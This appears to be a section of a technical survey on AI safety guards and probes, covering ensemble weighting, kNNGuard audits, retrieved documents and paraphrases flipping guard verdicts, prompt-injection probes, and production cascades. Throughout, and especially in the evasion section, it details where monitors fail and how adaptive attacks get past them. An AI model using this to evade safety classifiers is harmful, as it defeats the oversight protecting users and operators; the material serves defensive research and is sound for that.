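Abstention can work with a less precise score than weighting can. It needs one guard, a score that ranks the guard's verdicts by how likely they are to be correct, and a cut-off chosen on labelled data. If every score is too high by the same amount, the chosen cut-off will be higher by that amount and the system will accept the same verdicts. Weighting needs scores that are comparable across guards, and also a correction for errors the guards share.

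Abstention can also handle inputs that every guard gets wrong, provided the scores are low, because someone else then makes the decision. When all members agree, weighting their votes can change only the ensemble's confidence, unless a score below one half reverses a vote.

The drawback of abstention is that it can leave many verdicts for another reviewer. At a risk of 10%, the best estimators in *CorrectGuard* would send on 64% to 76% of verdicts. The guards were wrong on about a third or more of these inputs, so a system with better guards or easier traffic would send on fewer. But few operators could have people read most of their traffic, so the reviewer would usually have to be a stronger model, as in SafeRoute. The savings would then depend on how often the system called that model.

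An ensemble can weight its members' votes and then abstain when the total is close to zero. In the three-guard example, the verdict to flag had a 67% probability of being right, so an operator who wanted 90% would send the input to a reviewer. Abstaining reduces the damage from a small error in the weights, but it doesn't protect against the relabelling problem, where the ensemble counts three copies of one verdict as independent. Its estimate then rises from 70% to 93%, and the input never reaches the reviewer.

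## Audits and deployment reports on where the signals fail

Several audits examine how guards behave when one property of the input changes, such as its length, wording or accompanying documents. Such changes can make nearby examples less useful for predicting a guard's errors.

### How kNNGuard uses its neighbours

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) describes a guard that needs no training and weights its two branches differently for each input. It keeps a bank of 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts. One branch compares the input with the bank using the activations of an ordinary language model, and the other uses a small sentence encoder.

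The activation branch reads the activations at the last token in nine evenly spaced layers. In each layer it finds the 13 bank prompts closest to the input by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Each neighbour then votes with a weight of one over its distance d_i:

s_layer(x) = Σ (y_i / d_i) / Σ (1 / d_i),

where y_i is 1 for an unsafe neighbour and 0 for a safe one. The branch's score is a weighted average over the layers. A layer's weight grows with its Fisher ratio J, the squared distance between the mean safe and mean unsafe activations divided by the spread within the two classes, and equals exp(J) divided by the sum of exp(J) over all nine layers. The bank alone determines these weights, so they are the same for every input.

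The embedding branch takes the same kind of vote once, among the neighbours that the sentence encoder finds. The fusion rule then measures each branch's confidence as c = |s − 0.5|. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, the more confident branch decides alone. Otherwise the guard blends the scores:

s(x) = (c_act s_act + c_emb s_emb) / (c_act + c_emb).

Suppose the activation branch scores an input 0.80 and the embedding branch scores it 0.35. Their confidences are 0.30 and 0.15, so the final score is the activation branch's 0.80. If the activation branch had scored it 0.70, the confidences would differ by only 0.05, and the final score would be a blend of the two scores, 0.55.

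kNNGuard therefore weights its branches locally, but by confidence. It uses the neighbours' labels to classify the input and never counts how often either branch was right on those neighbours. It also discards most of the information in the distances. If ten of the 13 neighbours are unsafe and all lie 0.2 away, the layer's score is 10/13, or 0.77. If all 13 lie 0.9 away, the score is still 0.77, because a common factor cancels out of the formula.

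Mindgard, the security company that developed kNNGuard with Lancaster University, reports on its page *kNNGuard* (2026) that the guard reached an average F1 of 87.4% over six domains. F1 was 99.1% and 99.3% on two coding domains and 95.3% on medical prompts, so the average for the other three domains (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) was about 77%. Mindgard attributes the difference to prompts that people wrote to evade detection or that closely resemble legitimate requests. A vote of the nearest labels is least trustworthy for those prompts.

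### What happens to kNNGuard on long inputs

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard on inputs of up to about 6,500 tokens, using banks of prompts at most 256 tokens long. The tasks were harm moderation and hallucination detection, where the guard must decide whether a retrieved passage supports an answer. The table gives the activation branch's AUROC, averaged over two language models with about 4 billion parameters each.

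| Task | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm moderation | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Hallucination detection | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.556 |

On long inputs the branch does little better than random scoring. Ronchetti attributes this to a shift in the activations as prompts grow longer and to the detail lost when a single vector has to represent thousands of tokens.

The embedding branch held up much better on long moderation prompts, with an AUROC of 0.785, because its encoder happens to cut every text off after 256 tokens and so always compares short texts with short texts. In this dataset the harmful topic usually runs through the whole prompt, and the opening is enough to reveal it. On hallucinations the branch was near chance at every length. The encoder cut off the question and answer in every long input. It cut nothing from short inputs, but similarity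 between texts still could not show whether an answer followed from a passage.

Length may not explain the whole decline. Ronchetti compared different inputs at each length rather than lengthening the same ones. For hallucinations, all the short bank examples came from one dataset, HaluEval, while the test inputs came from six, so part of the fall from 0.994 is probably due to the change of source.

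#### Would distance have given a warning?

In the hallucination experiments, the mean distance to the 13 nearest neighbours rose from 0.706 on short inputs to 0.869 on long ones with one language model, and from 0.676 to 0.842 with the other. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 0.3, 13 neighbours at the first model's average distance have an effective count of 0.8 on short inputs and 0.2 on long ones. A rule that reduced the neighbours' evidence accordingly would have lowered its confidence on long inputs. kNNGuard's fusion rule can't do this because it uses only how far each score lies from 0.5.

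But the averages don't suggest a close relation between drift and error. Ronchetti also compared the mean activations of supported answers in each length group with those of supported answers in the bank. With one model, their cosine similarity fell from 0.840 on short inputs to 0.179 on medium ones, then rose to 0.255 on long ones. AUROC fell with each increase in length, so the branch did worse on long inputs than on medium ones, even though the medium ones were less similar to the bank. The audit doesn't report whether, among inputs of similar length, those with more distant neighbours produced more errors, and it didn't test a fusion rule gated by distance.

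Such a rule would probably have helped with moderation but not with hallucinations, and distance alone would not have shown which branch was better. On long moderation prompts, moving all the weight from the activation branch to the embedding branch would have raised AUROC from the fused guard's 0.721 to 0.785. On long hallucination inputs, the same change would have put all the weight on a branch with an AUROC of 0.479.

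### Repairs to the reference bank

Ronchetti tried several repairs that leave the language model unchanged. A mixed bank replaces half of the short examples with long ones. Length-matched banks keep short and long examples separate, so inputs over 256 tokens are compared only with examples over 512 tokens, and each bank has its own layer weights. The last two rows below add changes to the length-matched banks. One change is a sentence encoder that can read the whole prompt. The other is to score the prompt about every 256 tokens and average the two highest scores. All figures are AUROC on inputs over 1,000 tokens.

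| Version | Moderation: activation | Embedding | Fused | Hallucination: activation | Embedding | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 | 0.556 | 0.479 | 0.557 |
| Mixed bank | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.570 | 0.476 | 0.554 |
| Length-matched banks | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 | 0.607 | 0.489 | 0.515 |
| + encoder for long text | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 | 0.607 | 0.477 | 0.522 |
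| + scoring by window | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.562 | 0.467 | 0.484 |

Length-matched banks gave the best fused result on moderation, a gain of about 0.16, and did not change the verdicts on short prompts. The mixed bank lowered the fused AUROC on short prompts from 0.810 to 0.791 with one model and from 0.746 to 0.700 with the other. On medium-length hallucination inputs, the mixed bank raised the activation branch's score from 0.710 to 0.853, while the length-matched banks lowered it to 0.649. Ronchetti points out that medium inputs fall partly between the lengths of the two length-matched banks. The mixed bank also drew its examples from more sources, which may matter.

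Scoring by window greatly helped the activation branch on moderation, where a harmful passage can appear anywhere. It hurt on hallucination detection because the answer comes at the end, so the earlier windows contain nothing to check.

The fusion rule did poorly, and its score never beat the better branch by more than 0.001 in the ten comparisons. On hallucinations, the length-matched banks had raised the activation branch to 0.607, but fusing it with a near-random branch lowered the result to 0.515. Confidence gave the weaker branch too much influence, because a branch is confident when its neighbours share a label, whether or not that label has anything to do with the question.

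Choosing between the branches by their records on each task and length would have selected the better one in every row of the table. This is a coarse form of local reliability that uses task and length instead of a neighbourhood. Basing the choice on the test results themselves would be too favourable a test of the method, but several of the gaps between the branches are large enough that a modest labelled sample would probably have revealed them.

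### Retrieved documents

Many assistants look up documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes a guard's verdict on the same question. They took 6,795 harmful queries, added five Wikipedia passages to each, and ran five guards on both versions. Three were Llama Guard models and two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models with a moderation prompt.

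On average, the documents flipped 10.9% of the guards' verdicts on queries, and 72% of these flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The documents also flipped 8.4% of the verdicts on responses. The researchers labelled 150 of those response flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

The averages hide large differences between guards. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts on harmful queries, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse, which implies that its recall fell by roughly 19 percentage points. On harmless queries, it changed its verdicts less often than any other guard. The smaller gpt-oss model was among the steadiest at judging queries and the least steady at judging responses. An ensemble could use these differences if it had a separate labelled record of each guard's verdicts on queries and on responses.

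Adding one document had nearly the same effect as adding several. Random documents also flipped verdicts, in some guards more often than relevant ones did. The number and topic of documents are therefore weak predictors of which verdicts will change.

The direction of the change was more consistent. About 14% of verdicts flipped on 1,569 harmless queries chosen because guards tend to flag them wrongly, but only a third of those flips made the verdict wrong. Encyclopedia text apparently makes guards more likely to answer "safe", which reduces false alarms but increases missed harms. Local accuracy could therefore stay almost constant while both error rates changed, which is another reason to estimate recall and the false positive rate separately.

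She et al. did not measure density or the guards' accuracy on neighbouring examples. If the reference set contained only bare questions, the added passages would probably move every query far from it, and a distance signal would flag them all. In about eight of every 100 flagged queries, the documents would have made the verdict wrong. A reference set of questions with documents attached could be more useful, at least if its labels covered both harmful and harmless questions.

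Neither remedy in the study helped much. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason longer cut its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved text reduced flips for three of the five guards on queries and for all five on responses, but for four of the five it raised the share of query flips that were for the worse.

### Paraphrases

Paraphrases are a harder case for neighbour-based signals because the changed input stays close to the original. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model reword responses, then used the same model to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. They ran six guards on the rest. One guard gave a polite refusal a safety score of 0.98 but gave 0.41 to another refusal, which declined to take part in unsafe conversations.

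The researchers grouped the responses by the guard's score for the original, then counted those in each group for which at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict. The table shows the range across the six guards.

| Original verdict | Probability of being safe | Responses with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently safe | 0.75 or more | 0.06% to 0.80% |
| Ambiguous | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24% to 83% |
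| Confidently unsafe | 0.25 or less | 36% to 75% |

These rates are higher than the chance that any one paraphrase flips a verdict, so they can't be compared directly with the rates for retrieved documents. Confidence predicted stability well for safe verdicts but poorly for unsafe ones. An ensemble that gave both kinds of verdict the same weight at the same confidence would overrate the unsafe ones.

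The figures for confident flags are also less certain than the rest, because rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% for three of the guards suggest that the group contained few responses. Some of the flips may be justified, because the filtering model can accept pairs that differ in meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of those it classified as equivalent met the researchers' threshold for similar meaning. A stricter cut-off raised this to 92%, but the model then accepted only 7% of the pairs that met the threshold.

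Pinneri and Louizos report no density or neighbour accuracy for the flipped verdicts. Neither signal is likely to separate the two wordings, because an embedding that captures meaning places them close together, with nearly the same neighbours. The guard's verdict changes between them while the local estimate barely changes, so the smoothness assumption fails. A reference set with many wordings of each message could still show that a guard is unreliable in that region as a whole. The variance signal in ARHOCD, which compares a detector's scores across rewordings, responds to this failure more directly.

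The tested remedy trains each guard to score all paraphrases of a response similarly. The target leans towards the less safe scores in most cases, because training towards the mean or median made the guards call more responses safe and lowered their accuracy. Average flip rates, weighting the three groups equally, fell from 28–51% to 7–25%. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose by one to three points for five guards and hardly changed for the sixth.

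The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal or Shakespearean English. Flips fell for all six guards among confidently unsafe responses but rose for three among confidently safe ones. Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma's flips in the ambiguous group from 50% to 3%. Temperature scaling can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so the flips must have moved to the other groups.

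### Probes in new settings

Probes can learn features of a dataset that have nothing to do with harm, as Fomin's probes did with the source of a prompt.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar shortcut in probes that detect prompt injections. These are instructions that an outsider has placed in an email or file for an AI agent to read. The usual test compares the moment after the agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. Standard probes, which use the model's activations, reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on this test, but a simple classifier that used only position in the conversation and text length reached 0.91 to 0.98.

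The researchers then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also tested harmless notices in the attack's formatting (look-alikes) and ordinary instructions meant for a human reader. The table gives medians over six open models. Matched training adds clean runs, twins and look-alikes to the probe's harmless examples, and attacks in plain text to its harmful ones.

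| Flagged at the default threshold | Standard, familiar applications | Matched, familiar | Standard, new applications | Matched, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the matched examples removed most false alarms and barely reduced detection. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probes missed many more plain-text attacks at the same threshold. The matched probes still ranked those attacks above their clean counterparts better than standard probes did (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.78), so a lower threshold would catch some of the missed attacks.

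Kale and Vishwanath did not study local weighting, but a reference set built like the usual test would make the standard probe look very reliable locally, because the shortcut works on that set too. Clean twins expose this problem, and they also make good neighbours because they match an attack in everything except the injection.

Changing the data can degrade a probe more than changing the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes for harmful requests trained on four families of base models and applied them to later versions of those models. AUROC stayed about the same, although the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not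 suit another. Calibration also transfers poorly to new data.

The representation may be easier to improve. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) finds that asking the language model to classify the input makes its activations easier to separate across datasets, even when the requested labels are meaningless. kNNGuard also puts a classification instruction before each prompt, which may be one reason its neighbours are informative on short inputs.

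#### Long prompts in Google DeepMind's tests

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, mostly around 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99.1% of the harmful long prompts, and an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 87.9%.

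The average token score can miss harmful content in a long prompt because the many harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is +0.2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, which is above a threshold of zero, but −0.99 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

The researchers instead chose a probe that takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest. It missed 3.0% of the harmful long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Taking a maximum risks false alarms because a longer prompt offers more chances for one, and a probe that kept its highest token scores flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the windows but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

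In tests by Kramár and colleagues, no single detector was best on every kind of input. The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier. On attacks spread over several turns, the probe missed 26.3% and Flash 13.5%, though Flash also flagged more of the harmless multi-turn conversations. Kramár and colleagues did not list a change of language among their tests, so the best evidence on that shift is still the Swahili experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which a detector flagged unfamiliar but harmless inputs as harmful.

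### Why deliberate evasion defeats local evidence

A guard's local reliability estimate is based on the inputs that happened to fall in a region, and an attacker's inputs are not a random sample of those. Suppose a guard is right on 99% of ordinary inputs in a region. If an attacker looks for the other 1% and submits only those, the guard will nearly always be wrong, even though the 99% estimate is accurate for ordinary traffic.

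The problem is worse when a harmful input lies among harmless examples. The input looks familiar because density is high there, and its neighbours are all labelled safe. A guard that passed all 20 neighbours has a perfect local record, but this is only evidence that it passes harmless text. Without unsafe neighbours, nobody can estimate its recall. If the guard also passes the harmful input with high confidence, every signal supports the wrong verdict.

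Local weighting can add a weakness that fixed weights don't have. A sensitive guard may receive a low weight in a region of the input space because it raised many false alarms there. The other members can then outvote it when it correctly flags a harmful input in that region.

Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge that an attacker who knows about a probe can adapt inputs until the activations look harmless, but they do not study such attacks. Kramár and colleagues tested prompts that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection. The probe they selected missed 42.5% of these prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The probe with the lowest miss rate, 3.9%, also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

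Operators can add an attack to the reference set only after they notice it. Adding it is quick with kNNGuard, since Mindgard reports that building a bank of 100 examples takes about eight seconds, but the new example helps only with inputs that resemble that attack.

### Weights in production systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described cascades in which a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and a larger model checks only part of it. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Between the two, the larger model's classification replaces the probe's.

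The best version of the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. The researchers say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they don't say that the cascade itself is deployed.

How much the cascade relies on the probe for a given input depends only on the probe's own score. Both thresholds are set on validation data and are the same for a short question and a million-token prompt. If the probe gives an unfamiliar attack a confidently benign score, the cascade doesn't send it to Flash.

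*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a slightly different rule at Anthropic. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system runs a separate classifier and averages the two models' logits (their scores on the log-odds scale). Otherwise it uses the probe's score alone. If the probe's logit is +1 and the classifier's is −3, the average is −1. The two models get equal weight in every exchange that reaches this stage, whatever its topic, length or language.

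The probe and classifier worked well together partly because they differed. The probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier reduced successful attacks more than combining the two classifiers. This is consistent with the failure of Feng and colleagues' five guards, which were highly correlated. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system increases computation by only about 1%.

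Neither company describes weighting ensemble members by their record on similar examples or by the density of data near the input. Their systems use confidence, global thresholds and, in Anthropic's case, an equally weighted average. Other developers may use different methods, and companies have reasons not to publish details of their defences.

### Failures and tested remedies

| Failure | Signal affected | Observed evidence | Tested remedy |
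|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs longer than the reference examples | Neighbours' labels | Ronchetti: activation branch falls from 0.742 to 0.554 AUROC on moderation | Length-matched banks raise it to 0.722, and scoring by window to 0.828 |
| One branch has no relevant information | Confidence used as a weight | Ronchetti: on long hallucination inputs, fusion scores 0.515 and the activation branch alone 0.607 | Leaving out the embedding branch |
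| Retrieved documents added to a query or response check | Guard's verdict; density and neighbour accuracy not measured | She and colleagues: 10.9% of verdicts on queries and 8.4% on responses flip | Longer reasoning and new instructions, with small effects |
| Paraphrase | Confidence in unsafe verdicts; density and neighbour accuracy not measured | Pinneri and Louizos: 36% to 75% of confidently unsafe responses have a paraphrase that flips the verdict | Consistency training, with mixed results on new styles |
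| Probe learns position and formatting | Record on held-out examples | Kale and Vishwanath: standard probes flag 80% of clean twins in familiar applications | Matched examples cut this to 17%, but in new applications the probe misses more plain-text attacks |
| Threshold moved to another dataset | Probe score | *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*: 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful are flagged | None; the paper advises recalibrating on local data |
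| Harmful text in a very long prompt | Average probe score | Kramár and colleagues: a linear probe misses 99.1% | Highest average over short windows cuts this to 3.0% |
| Deliberate evasion | Probe score; in principle also density and local record | Kramár and colleagues: the selected probe misses 42.5% of rewritten attacks | None that significantly reduces adaptive attacks |
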